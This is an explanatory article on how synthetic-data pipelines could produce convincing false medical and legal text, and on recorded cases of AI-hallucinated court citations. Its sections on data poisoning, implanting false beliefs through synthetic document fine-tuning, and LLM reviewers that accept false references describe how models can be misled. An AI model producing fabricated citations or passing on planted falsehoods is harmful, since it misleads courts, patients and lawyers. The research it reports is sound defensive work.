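# Misuse of synthetic data to produce convincing false medical and legal content

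## What is synthetic medical and legal data, and what counts as misusing it?

Synthetic data is data that a computer program generates to stand in for real-world data. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use it to train and test their systems, and it is especially appealing in medicine and law because patient records and court files are hard to get. The same methods can also produce false text that looks genuine, such as the notes of a patient who never existed or a judgment that no court gave. Misuse begins when someone knowingly passes such text off as real. Most recorded cases of false medical and legal text from AI are accidents, however, and it is important to distinguish them from deliberate deception.

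### The basic terms

The text in question comes from large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that have learned from a very large body of writing and that write by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment (a "token"). This process favours likely words and does not check whether the resulting sentence is true, so an LLM can state a wrong dose in well-written clinical prose.

Definitions of synthetic data differ in breadth. Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2026), in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*, use one from a report for the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, which defines it as data that a purpose-built model or algorithm generates to solve a data-science task. They sort it into three types. Transformed data is made by altering collected records, for example when a hospital shifts patients' ages or test results within a range to hide who they are. Augmented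 data adds artificial examples to a real collection that has gaps. Simulated data relies almost entirely on background knowledge of how the world works. Cofone and colleagues argue that the quality of this knowledge matters at least as much as the presence of real data. A simulation of a game can be reliable with no collected data because the rules are known, while bad assumptions can make even a dataset derived directly from real records unreliable.

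A general-purpose LLM has learned some medicine and law, but it makes mistakes that a specialist would not. Domain adaptation is further training that fits the model to one field. Developers often do this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little more on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, on questions and answers that an LLM had written from the text of German statutes. Both models then answered questions about German law more accurately. *LegalOne* (2026), which presents a family of models for legal reasoning, used synthetic text before the fine-tuning stage. An LLM turned textbooks, commentaries and academic papers into step-by-step arguments, because judges and scholars often leave part of their logic unstated.

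### Why medicine and law use artificial text

In medicine, the main reason for using synthetic data is privacy. In *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026), Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues describe the approval process for research on patient records as often slow or unsuccessful, even though they work for NHS England, which oversees the English health service. Removing names does not always satisfy the approvers. An LLM can instead write notes that resemble real ones in style and medical content but contain no real patient information. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the technique, gives this as an example of its appeal.

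Synthetic data protects patients' privacy less than it might seem to. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, point out that synthetic notes as useful as real ones may carry some of the same privacy risk. They also give a second reason to use synthetic data, which is that expert labels are expensive. A model that sorts patients' messages by urgency needs thousands of messages that a clinician has already sorted. With synthetic text, the developer can choose the urgency first and have the LLM write a message to match, so the message is already labeled, though somebody should still check that the label fits. The developer can also generate as many examples of rare diseases as they like, even though hospitals hold few.

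Courts tend to be cautious about opening their files, and good material for fine-tuning legal models is so scarce that developers turn to synthetic datasets, according to *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the field. Licensing is another difficulty. Bashir and colleagues worked from statutes because an existing German collection of laypeople's questions with expert answers came from an internet forum, and they considered the right to reuse it debatable.

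*Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (Kapania, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) shows how ordinary synthetic data has become, drawing on interviews with 29 AI practitioners and responsible AI experts in the United States. Practitioners described making synthetic legal documents and medical records because privacy or compliance rules kept them from using real ones. Their checks were mostly informal. They usually scrolled through samples, which they called "spot-checking" or "eyeballing", and one admitted that people under deadline pressure did not want to do the validation.

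### Four kinds of text that people confuse

A fictional patient note is not misuse if it is honestly labelled. Poulett and colleagues published 20 to 50 notes for each of 70 invented patients and declared the whole collection synthetic. Similarly, some of the German legal training questions describe a short imaginary situation and ask how the statute applies to it, as a law school exam might.

A hallucination is false content that a model produces without anyone intending it. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) examined real hospital notes that LLMs had reworded. The factual claims were generally accurate, but the reworded notes left out information or added some that the originals lacked. In law, the standard example is a lawyer who asks an LLM for a precedent and receives the name, court and date of a decision that does not exist.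 A lawyer who cites it in a filing without looking it up has been careless, perhaps culpably so, but nobody invented the case on purpose.

In deliberate fabrication, someone intends to deceive. For example, a claimant might have an LLM write a discharge summary for an operation that never took place and send it to an insurer, or a litigant might have one write a judgment that supports their argument and file it knowing that no court issued it.

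Lastly, machine-written text can be true. A leaflet that correctly restates a clinical guideline is sound advice whether a person or a machine wrote it. The same goes for an accurate summary of section 433 of the German Civil Code, which requires a seller to hand over the goods and a buyer to pay for them.

These examples raise two questions: whether a person or a machine wrote the text, and whether what it states or cites is correct. Origin detection software tries to answer the first and claim checking addresses the second, but answering one doesn't answer the other. A perfect origin detector would flag the correct leaflet and pass a forged judgment that somebody had typed by hand.

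Journal editors hold much the same view. *Generative AI in Publishing* (Yan, Glickman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a panel where editors of statistical and medical journals discussed their AI policies. According to the panel, synthetic data is not fabrication if researchers report where it came from and can justify its role, but it is wrong to present it as direct observation. Disclosure also doesn't excuse false material, so an author who admits to using an LLM is still at fault for citing an article that doesn't exist.

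Intent is harder to establish than origin or truth, because the wording contains no evidence of it. A careless lawyer and a dishonest litigant could submit the same imaginary judgment, word for word. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as messages, a motive or what the person did when challenged. A count of nonexistent citations in court filings therefore measures false content and should not be read as a count of frauds.

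Text can also change category after it is written. If someone copies a synthetic note out of its dataset without its label, the next reader sees only a convincing patient record. Apartsin and Aperstein therefore want the label to stay attached to synthetic text wherever it circulates.

### Whom false content can reach

The public is the most obvious audience. A person with a new diagnosis or an eviction notice may act on what they read in an article or a chatbot's answer, and usually lacks the training to check it.

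Courts, medical journals, insurers and hospitals also take documents as evidence and base decisions on them. They employ people who can check the documents, but when they accept a false one, they lend it their authority. Yan and colleagues describe how other authors repeat a false citation once a journal has printed it, spreading the error through later literature. One of the editors, Minge Xie, caught a fabricated reference before publication and rejected the manuscript.

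The remaining audience is other AI systems, which learn from text or look it up to answer questions. False text may enter their material by accident, or someone may plant it there, which is known as data poisoning. Apartsin and Aperstein worry about the accidental route because a medical error in fluent synthetic text can corrupt the labels from which the next model learns. These systems in turn answer patients, lawyers and researchers, so they can pass on a falsehood that no person has read before.

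### Where the concern was stated

*Best Practices and Lessons Learned on Synthetic Data* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2024), a review written largely at Google DeepMind, gives an early, general account of misuse, the first of its three concerns about synthetic data. The researchers feared that people would use increasingly human-like output to impersonate others, manipulate public opinion or influence politics, and that readers would come to distrust even legitimate sources. They called for guidelines and better ways to detect synthetic misinformation. Their passage on misuse does not single out medicine or law.

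*MisSynth* (Poliakov and Shvai, 2025) is more directly relevant because it describes synthetic data that was made to combat health misinformation but could also help spread it. Poliakov and Shvai wanted LLMs to get better at recognising misinformation that distorts real science. Such misinformation typically combines an accurate premise with a fallacious one, so that together they seem to support a claim that the accurate premise alone does not. One argument in the benchmark they used starts from the accurate observation that certain immune cells remained detectable in people who had recovered from COVID-19, and concludes that immunity likely lasts for years. Real examples with expert labels are scarce, so Poliakov and Shvai had an LLM generate 901 more fallacies from scientific articles and fine-tuned other models on them. Llama 3.1's score at classifying fallacies rose from 0.334 to 0.711,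 where 1 is perfect. But the dataset is public and contains plausible bad arguments about health. Poliakov and Shvai acknowledge that no medical expert reviewed it and that malicious actors could use it to spread misinformation more effectively.

Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSynth*, raise a different worry, about consistency. Their system first plans each piece of text under formal rules, called a schema, and an LLM then puts the plan into words. The plan cannot break the rules, so a rule against diagnosing pregnancy in a male patient would always hold. On logic puzzles, every output obeyed the rules, compared with 12.4 per cent for an ordinary LLM alone. The developers concede that the system would enforce a schema for coherent disinformation just as efficiently, since the validity it guarantees is "logical, not moral". The worry is reasonable because contradictions can give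 a forgery away. However, the developers tested the system on encyclopaedia-style facts, tables and puzzles, not on clinical notes or legal documents.

*NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes a general-purpose toolkit, gives a similar caution. It mentions persuasive text and phishing-like examples as possible misuses, and adds that people may treat generated records as real observations, which can happen without bad intent.

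Each of these warnings is a short passage in a work about something else, and none describes a person who used a synthetic dataset to deceive anyone. Poliakov and Shvai did not test whether their fallacies persuade readers, or whether the fallacies would help a deceiver who already has access to an ordinary chatbot. The warnings show that people who build these tools consider misuse possible, but not how likely it is.

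### Why the two fields are exposed

Doctors and lawyers read a great deal of text by people they have never met, and they rely heavily on its form when deciding whether to trust it. They expect certain headings and abbreviations in a discharge summary, and the parties, court and numbered paragraphs in a judgment. LLMs reproduce these conventions easily. Apartsin and Aperstein observe that a passage can be coherent sentence by sentence and still contain an invented contraindication or an implausible vital sign, which a check for fluency alone would miss.

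Format alone can make fictional medical cases pass for real ones, as an episode with no reported AI involvement shows. For 25 years the journal *Paediatrics & Child Health* ran short teaching columns about imaginary patients, without a disclaimer. In March 2026 it issued corrections to 138 of them, according to Retraction Watch's *A medical journal says the case reports it has published* (2026). The journal's publisher apologised in the Canadian Paediatric Society's *Separating fact from fiction* (2026), denied any intention to mislead, and conceded that readers had made "an understandable assumption" in taking the cases for real. The cases had already affected more than 2,000 studies, according to the headline figure in *'Deeply troubling'*, a report from the Investigative Journalism Bureau (IJB) at the University of Toronto. Several physicians who wrote for the series had always understood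 their cases to be fictional.

Errors in these fields also do more harm than errors in most writing. A wrong dose can injure a patient, and a wrong statement of the law can cause someone to lose a home or a case. According to figures that Apartsin and Aperstein cite, communication failures played a part in 30 per cent of malpractice cases and in 1,744 deaths over five years. These figures come from ordinary care and don't measure the effects of synthetic text, but they give an idea of how much treatment depends on accurate communication.

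An outsider can usually detect a fake court judgment more easily than a fake patient record. Where courts publish their decisions, anyone can check whether a cited judgment exists. Patient records are confidential, and the rules that lead developers to use synthetic notes also prevent most readers from checking whether a note belongs to a real person.

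## How does a generation pipeline work, and what would it give a deceiver?

In a generation pipeline, developers choose source material, have an LLM write text from it, filter the results and use what remains to train or test a model. Most of the quality checks compare the text with its source. They work well when the source is true, but they could also improve text based on a false source. How much a pipeline would help a deceiver depends on what it can do that an ordinary chatbot cannot.

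### From statutes to a fine-tuned model

Bashir and colleagues described their German-law pipeline in January 2026. They started with the text of the Civil Code, the Criminal Code, the Social Code and the Basic Law (Germany's constitution). They stored each section with its number and the name of its law, so that anyone could trace an answer to the provision behind it.

An LLM then wrote questions and answers at four levels of difficulty. One example starts from section 857 of the Civil Code, under which possession passes to the heir. The easiest question asks what happens to a person's possession when they die. At the second level, a client asks whether he must wait for court proceedings before he can get at his late brother's belongings. The answer must name the statute but the question must not, so a model trained on the pair has to learn which provision covers an everyday problem. The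 third level adds a short story, in which a tenant dies, the heir is still days away, and an acquaintance removes valuables from the flat. The fourth level combines several sections. Its example involves a separated couple, a creditor and a death during a divorce, and the answer needs three provisions. The LLM had instructions to write nothing if the supplied sections did not support such a case.

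Answers at every level had to be based only on the supplied text. Developers call this requirement grounding, and it is the pipeline's main protection against hallucination.

A separate step, which the team calls the reviewer, then enforced the requirement. GPT-4 received the same statute text with the candidate pairs and checked whether the text answered the question, whether it fully supported the answer, and whether the pair repeated another one. It could discard pairs but not add any, and it kept 23,905 of the 31,777 candidates, or about 75 per cent. As Bashir and colleagues write, most rejections in absolute numbers were at the two easier levels, where paraphrases pile up, but the scenario questions at the third level lost the largest share, 37 per cent, compared with 17 and 26 per cent at the levels below. An LLM may stray from its source more often when it has to invent a story, although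 all 441 pairs at the fourth level passed.

The team used the surviving pairs to fine-tune Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and Gemma 3, which has 12 billion. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained a small added set, which saves a lot of computing. Each run took nine to ten hours on a single data-centre graphics processor.

The tests used statute sections and legal web documents that were not in the training data. GPT-4.1 graded the open-ended answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting for comparison.

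| Test | Llama 3.1 before | Llama 3.1 after | Gemma 3 before | Gemma 3 after | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Code, open questions | 39.2 | 59.2 | 36.8 | 76.4 | 74.7 |
| Web documents, open questions | 43.0 | 55.4 | 38.7 | 54.5 | 77.2 |
| Civil Code, multiple choice | 64.0 | 68.2 | 67.0 | 75.1 | 78.8 |
| Web documents, multiple choice | 60.9 | 66.1 | 66.8 | 71.2 | 72.0 |

Despite its small size, Gemma 3 overtook GPT-5 on open questions about the Civil Code. But multiple-choice scores rose by only 4 to 8 points, so some of the improvement on open questions may come from learning the kind of answer that the grader scored highly.

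The design of the pipeline mattered. For comparison, the team had GPT-4 write 15,734 pairs from a single instruction, with no levels and no reviewer. Training on these pairs lowered Llama 3.1's score on open questions about web documents from 43.0 to 35.4 per cent. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the levels from that of the reviewer, because the simpler version lacked both.

### Patient notes that agree with one another

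A legal question and its answer can stand alone, but a hospital's notes on one patient have to be consistent with each other. If the surgeon records an operation on the left knee on Tuesday, Wednesday's ward round note cannot refer to the right one. Poulett and colleagues designed the NHS England pipeline around this problem and described it in June 2026. It has five stages and uses no real patient data.

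The pipeline first creates patients. A simulator called Synthea supplies basic details that fit the UK population, and an LLM, GPT-4o, adds others such as the next of kin. GPT-4o at first gave almost every patient a penicillin allergy. This would not have looked odd in a single record, but it was unrealistic across the group, so the team now draws allergies at random according to national rates. Each patient then receives a reason for admission from a hand-picked table that accounts for age and sex, and GPT-4o fills in the ward, current medication and medical history. These two stages make the patients plausible as a group.

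The third stage writes a timeline of the hospital stay, starting with a list of dated events and a short summary of each. Another LLM call judges whether the list is realistic and can rewrite parts of it. The pipeline adds staff, details and decisions only after this check. The timelines were worse when the team asked for everything at once. This stage does the most to keep the notes consistent, because they all draw on the same timeline.

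In the fourth stage, GPT-4o writes one note for each event. It receives the patient's details and only the events up to that point, so a note from the second day cannot reveal a complication on the fifth. A clinician helped design the layout for each type of note, and every invented member of staff keeps the same writing style throughout the stay. A validator, another LLM call, compares the note with the timeline and corrects it if something important is missing or different. The last stage adds abbreviations, typing errors and sign-offs to make the notes as untidy as real ones.

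Clinicians read the output in several rounds and found that the notes were too wordy, used some unrealistic headings and abbreviations, and did not record that a doctor had ruled out certain warning symptoms. The team dealt with these problems but lists others that remain, such as nursing entries that appear too often. It also expects the notes to reflect average cases better than the conflicting findings and complications of real hospital care. No clinician reviewed the released version, and the comments on earlier versions don't show whether a doctor would mistake one of the notes for a real one.

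Checks like these are far from universal. *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models* (Rao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined 59 biomedical studies and found that people had assessed the synthetic data in 44.1 per cent of them. About three quarters of the studies produced their data by prompting an LLM, without first training one for the purpose, so a pipeline can be more like a chatbot than the two examples above suggest.

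### Agreement with the source is not truth

The reviewer in the German pipeline cannot check whether a statute is in force or whether parliament ever passed it. It judges answers against whatever text it is given. This works because Bashir and colleagues supplied genuine statutes, but an answer can still match one section and be wrong because another section contains an exception. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) points out that an answer can also quote a provision correctly even though a later document has replaced it.

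The medical pipeline deliberately uses a fictional source, a timeline of a hospital stay that never happened, and the validator approves notes that match it. This deceives nobody as long as the notes stay labeled as synthetic, but it shows that such a check can work even when the source describes nothing real.

The same is true of CircuitSynth, the rule-based planning system from Cheng and colleagues. Its developers report "factuality" scores of 0.97 to 0.99 out of 1, but the score measures how closely the text follows the plan, so a text that faithfully expressed a false plan would score just as well. They acknowledge that the system would also follow malicious rules efficiently, which is a consequence of this design.

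Suppose the source is an invented statute or a guideline with a dangerous dose. The generator would base its text on the falsehood. The reviewer would keep whatever agreed with the source and could discard a correct answer because the source didn't support it. The remaining text would be false but well formatted, varied in wording and consistent, partly because the review had removed contradictions that might have warned a reader.

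This is an inference from how the systems work. Bashir and colleagues, Poulett and colleagues, and Cheng and colleagues did not test their systems on a source meant to deceive, and no one appears to have run a legal or medical pipeline on a false statute or guideline and then shown the results to readers. But several experiments test parts of the argument.

### Would the reviewer object?

The argument assumes that the reviewer accepts the source it receives, but an LLM might use what it learned in training to reject an obviously false text.

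In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 LLMs general-knowledge questions with a reference answer and asked them to grade other answers against it. They then swapped the correct reference for a wrong one, so a model that followed its instructions would mark the wrong answer as correct. Many of the models relied on their own knowledge instead. On science questions, GPT-4o's agreement with the reference fell from 98.5 to 49.8 per cent when the new reference was a random answer of the same type, and to 77.1 per cent when it was a plausible wrong answer.

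An engineer would see this as a fault, because the models were disobeying the grading instructions, but in a pipeline with a false source it would be a modest safeguard. That safeguard seems to be disappearing. GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the study, graded according to the false reference at least 95 per cent of the time on every set of questions. Even the older models were easier to mislead with a plausible falsehood, which is the kind a deceiver would choose.

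Shah and colleagues found that newer models also defer to a supplied record even when given better evidence. They asked four LLMs to check whether answers cited internet technical standards that newer standards had replaced. The models received the title, date and summary of both documents. In some runs they also received a line from an official-looking record that wrongly listed the old document as still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations without that line, but only one with it. GPT-5.5 went from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9 and the smaller Gemma 4 from 13 to none. In most of the missed cases, the models reported no problem.

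How the record was presented made a large difference. When Shah and colleagues described the same line as an unverified note, three of the four models caught most of what they had missed, although they also raised more false alarms. So an LLM can treat a source as unreliable if its instructions allow it. The German reviewer's instructions don't, because they require it to judge each answer by the statute text alone.

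Neither experiment used statutes or clinical guidelines, but Shah and colleagues cite a legal benchmark in which models relied too heavily on false sources that looked authoritative, and larger models seemed more susceptible. A reviewer model is therefore most likely to reject a claim that contradicts something very well known. It offers much less protection against a made-up exception in a minor regulation because it has probably learned nothing about that regulation.

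### Experiments with false sources

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied a common form of synthetic data in which an LLM rewrites web pages in cleaner prose. They planted several kinds of unwanted text in the pages and had GPT-4o mini paraphrase them. Strings of random characters survived in only 1.2 per cent of the documents, but fluent claims that one product or company was better than a rival survived in 65.3 per cent. These claims were slanted comparisons, one of them between vaccine makers, and not false statements of law or medicine.

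AI safety researchers have come closest to a full test. In a technique called synthetic document fine-tuning, they teach a model something false to study how its knowledge can change. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) described in detail a world in which a false claim was true, including background and consequences. An LLM used this description to write tens of thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents, which it also criticised and revised. The description plays the same role as the statute in the German pipeline, except that the researchers knew it was false.

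The documents were consistent enough to change the models trained on them. Slocum and colleagues tried 24 false claims, usually one at a time, on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. The trained models generally gave answers that fitted the false claim, used it in related tasks and defended it when another LLM argued against it. The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a different law of gravity. One trained model used the false law to solve physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text about it. The synthetic documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does.

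The pipeline in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) filters documents for coherence and for staying on topic, but not for truth, since every document is supposed to assert something false. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used 40,000 documents of roughly 500 tokens for each of several false claims, including some on subjects close to medicine and law. One set concerned the US Food and Drug Administration's approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. Another stated that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban, which they had actually rejected.

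These experiments support the first half of the argument, since they show that pipelines can turn a false description into a large body of text that agrees with it. They leave the second half open because the text was tested on other models, not on people. A document that helps change an LLM might still look ridiculous to a pharmacist. It is also a separate question whether a model that has learned deliberately false advice would pass it on to patients.

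### What a pipeline adds to a chatbot

A deceiver who wants a single document has little need for a generation pipeline, because an ordinary chatbot can already write a false legal brief or a misleading health leaflet in a few seconds. A claimant who wants one fake discharge summary, for example, gains little from a system that produces thousands, and would waste time training a model. No study appears to have compared what a deceiver could do with a chatbot and with a pipeline, so the pipeline's advantage has to be estimated from its separate effects.

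Volume is the most visible of these, but it is easy to overrate. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, gave LLMs false claims about invented people, backed by reports from invented news outlets, and asked whether the claims were true. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64 per cent of the claims with one report, 76 per cent with three identical reports, and all of them with three reports in different words. For phi4, a smaller model, the figures were 21, 90 and 97 per cent. More reports did not always raise acceptance. Llama 3.2 accepted 71 per cent of the claims after three identical reports but only 44 per cent after ten, and it accepted fewer claims when the three reports were worded differently than when they were identical.

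Anyone with a chatbot can produce three reports. Someone who wants to flood search results or influence the material other models learn from needs many more, and variety helps too. Slocum and colleagues found that training on many kinds of document changed a model more thoroughly than training on paraphrases of one description. A pipeline supplies this variety systematically. The one in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a paper on AI safety training, combines a few hundred behaviours with about a hundred types of document to produce thousands of texts without the repetition that comes from a single prompt. Variety also makes it harder to tell that the texts have the same author. In a test by Metales and colleagues, software that looks for near-copies linked 92 per cent of lightly edited news reprints to their originals, but none of the versions that an LLM had reworded.

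For forged records, consistency probably matters more than volume. An insurer that doubts a discharge summary can ask for the rest of the file, and someone using a chatbot would then have to keep dozens of notes consistent. The NHS England pipeline routinely keeps notes consistent. This advantage may shrink as chatbots improve, because parts of the pipeline exist to make up for weaknesses in GPT-4o, which often broke off long timelines before the end and had to be told to continue. Even if the notes agree, the hospital named in them can check whether it ever treated the patient.

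Structured records, such as tables of admissions or test results, have gone through a similar change. According to *Repurposing Image Diffusion Models for Adversarial Synthetic Structured Data* (2026), faking a convincing table of patient histories took specialised software or hand-made statistical methods a few years ago. The paper studies what an adversary could do by adapting image generators to the task. It is one of the few works to start from deliberate fabrication, although it deals with tables, not written notes.

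Specialist formatting gives a deceiver a limited advantage, because current chatbots can already reproduce the format of a discharge summary or a judgment. The NHS England team's additions came mostly from clinicians, who noticed omissions that a layperson would have missed. Because the team published its code, some of that expertise is now available to people who have never worked in a hospital. The German pipeline is much less useful to a forger, since it writes questions and answers rather than court documents. The fallacies that Poliakov and Shvai generated from scientific articles are short pieces of bad reasoning, which someone would still have to work into a persuasive article.

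The remaining difference is that a company that runs a chatbot can refuse a request, keep records of it and close the account, but it can't do this when someone runs an open model on their own computer. Fine-tuning can make a small open model competitive in a narrow field, as Gemma 3's results on the Civil Code show. Bashir and colleagues still used GPT-4 to prepare their data, so a provider could in principle have noticed a suspicious project at that stage. But a small model can generate the text too. In *MedSyn*, Kumichev, Blinov and colleagues (2024) generated Russian clinical notes with GPT-4 and with a fine-tuned Llama model of 7 billion parameters, giving both a list of symptoms for each disease. GPT-4 followed the instructions more closely, but the small model's notes were about as useful as GPT-4's, and sometimes more so, for training software that assigns diagnosis codes. This suggests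 that the notes had realistic content, though it doesn't show that they could deceive people.

Small models also make mistakes that can expose a forgery. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of legal question answering in Thailand, checked the statute sections that 33 models cited. The 13 proprietary models invented almost none. A group of Thai models with 8 billion parameters invented between 2.0 and 23.8 per cent of the sections they cited, and other models still invented sections after special legal training. Across all models, most of the invented citations named a law that does not exist, which anyone with access to the statute book can discover. However, two open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek did about as well as the proprietary ones. A deceiver could therefore use an open model to avoid a provider's oversight without a high rate of invented citations, but this may require much more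 computing power than the single graphics processor on which Bashir and colleagues trained their models.

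## What false content has appeared so far, and how much of it was deliberate?

Most of the false legal and medical text on record consists of citations to court decisions and research articles that do not exist. When judges have asked how such citations got into a filing, filers have often explained that someone trusted an AI tool and did not check its answer. The clearest examples of deliberate fabrication are videos that imitate real doctors and a handful of forged documents, although the evidence that AI produced the documents is sometimes weak.

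### Mata v. Avianca

The first prominent case began as a personal injury claim in New York against the airline Avianca. The claimant's lawyers needed precedents to stop the court from dismissing the claim. Their research subscription gave them little access to federal decisions, so they used ChatGPT. Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records that they cited at least six decisions that no court had issued, with quotations. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers filed what looked like copies of the opinions instead of withdrawing the citations. ChatGPT had also written these copies, which cited more invented cases.

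On 22 June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a false opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, mainly because of what they did after the challenge. He cited "acts of conscious avoidance", meaning they had avoided learning what they had reason to suspect. The first filing looks careless, but the second is much harder to excuse.

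Castel attached one of the invented decisions, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, to his order, with a watermark warning against citing it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal research services, added the full text anyway. They also turned its citations into links, which led to other fake cases. Within a few days both services had removed the text, added disclaimers and replaced the decision with an image. Nobody involved in this step believed the case or wanted to spread it. The services added the false text because it was part of a genuine court document.

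The correction seems to have worked. By June 2026, other courts had cited Mata 289 times by Lexis's count, but only one had cited Varghese, and it did so while describing the danger of hallucinated cases.

### How many court cases there are

Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches in Paris, started his database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem for the courts. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 cases from 12 countries in the first months. By the end of December 2025 there were 712, about 90 per cent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin's page listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, found 2,184 on the page in October, and Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations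 in legal filings*, puts the total at 2,334 on 23 November.

The problem appears to have begun to shrink. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the first part of the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

That may be right, but some of the fall could be due to the delay in finding cases. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390. If they are grouped by decision date, the other 944 cases in the database date from before 2026. Yet the database held only 712 cases at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have found more than 200 of the older ones later. The counts for the most recent quarters will probably grow in the same way, though perhaps not by enough to cancel the decline.

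Each entry in Charlotin's database is a decision in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, usually fake citations but sometimes other AI-generated arguments. He leaves out mere allegations, except for some judicial decisions where AI use remains unconfirmed. He doesn't try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court. A single entry can cover twenty false citations, and a false citation that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored doesn't appear.

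Vaquill AI downloaded the database and found that only 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction. Many of the other cases ended with a warning or an order to explain. The database cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings prepared with AI are correct.

Counts of British cases vary widely with the method used. A tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). *England and Wales Courts* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing the Guardian's coverage, reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 affected by undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools in 2026. In one of these, a dispute worth $21 million between two Nigerian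 oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI tool had invented and attributed to a senior judge.

### Who files the false citations

People who represent themselves account for about 60 per cent of the American cases and lawyers for about 40 per cent. UNC Law Library gives this split for the 1,058 cases that the database listed in early June 2026. It had hardly changed by October, when Vaquill AI counted 885 entries for self-represented litigants and 587 for lawyers. People without a lawyer may have no legal training or paid research service, so they are more likely to need a chatbot's help and less able to check its answers.

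For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, studied the lawyers in 114 American cases from the database, dating from June 2023 to early October 2025. She identified their firms from court orders, dockets and firms' websites. Of the 129 firms and government offices, half were solo practices and 39.5 per cent were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. The false material came from the claimant's side in 56 per cent of the cases and from the defence in 31 per cent. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, including one whom courts called out four times in 30 days.

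Pfefferkorn links the pattern to heavy caseloads and a lack of support staff. That explanation is plausible, but the figures don't show that lawyers in small firms are more careless. Small practices make up much of the American legal profession, and the analysis does not compare their share of the cases with their share of all court filings. Large firms may also catch more errors before filing, or settle the matter before a judge writes about it.

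### When false authority reaches a ruling

A false citation in a filing can waste the court's time. It becomes more serious when a judge or arbitrator adopts it, because the resulting decision affects people's rights and other lawyers may rely on it.

Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence for murder in Georgia, asked for a new trial. The trial judge refused in an order that the prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, had largely drafted. The Supreme Court of Georgia later found nine citations in the order that either did not exist or did not support the points they were cited for. At the hearing, Leslie told the court that she did not believe they had been in her draft, and said that the order had since been revised. In an affidavit nine days later, she admitted that she had used AI to write both her briefs and the proposed order and had not checked the citations. She also identified twelve more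 citations that did not support her arguments.

Several people could have caught the errors. The judge signed the order as drafted, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), and Payne's own lawyer told the court that he had not noticed anything wrong with the cases. Justice Land (2026), in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, cancelled the order, sent the case back, and instructed that neither side's lawyers write the new one. The court did not decide whether Payne deserved a new trial, and she had to wait for a new ruling because of errors unrelated to her own arguments.

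In Quebec, an arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed a medical clinic's claim that a health authority owed it 1,225,000 Canadian dollars. His award cited a scholarly article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award, none of which existed. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes the court's decision as the first publicly reported annulment of an award because of AI-generated reasoning. Without needing a technical expert, the judge inferred from the award itself, on the balance of probabilities, that AI was involved, and concluded that the arbitrator had handed part of his job to AI.

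Jeanniot gave a different account to a trade publication. He said he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities, which he did not verify. If so, he reached the conclusion himself, which would be less serious than letting the tool decide the case, but the parties still received an award whose only legal authorities did not exist.

The evidence of AI use is weaker in an Indian insolvency case. In August 2024 a tribunal in Mumbai allowed insolvency proceedings against Essel Infraprojects, a company that had guaranteed another company's bank loans. An appeal tribunal upheld the order and repeated six of its citations without noticing the errors. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank*, the Supreme Court checked all six. Three did not exist. Two led to real judgments that did not contain the quoted paragraph. The last gave the wrong name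 for a real judgment and quoted a paragraph that wasn't in it.

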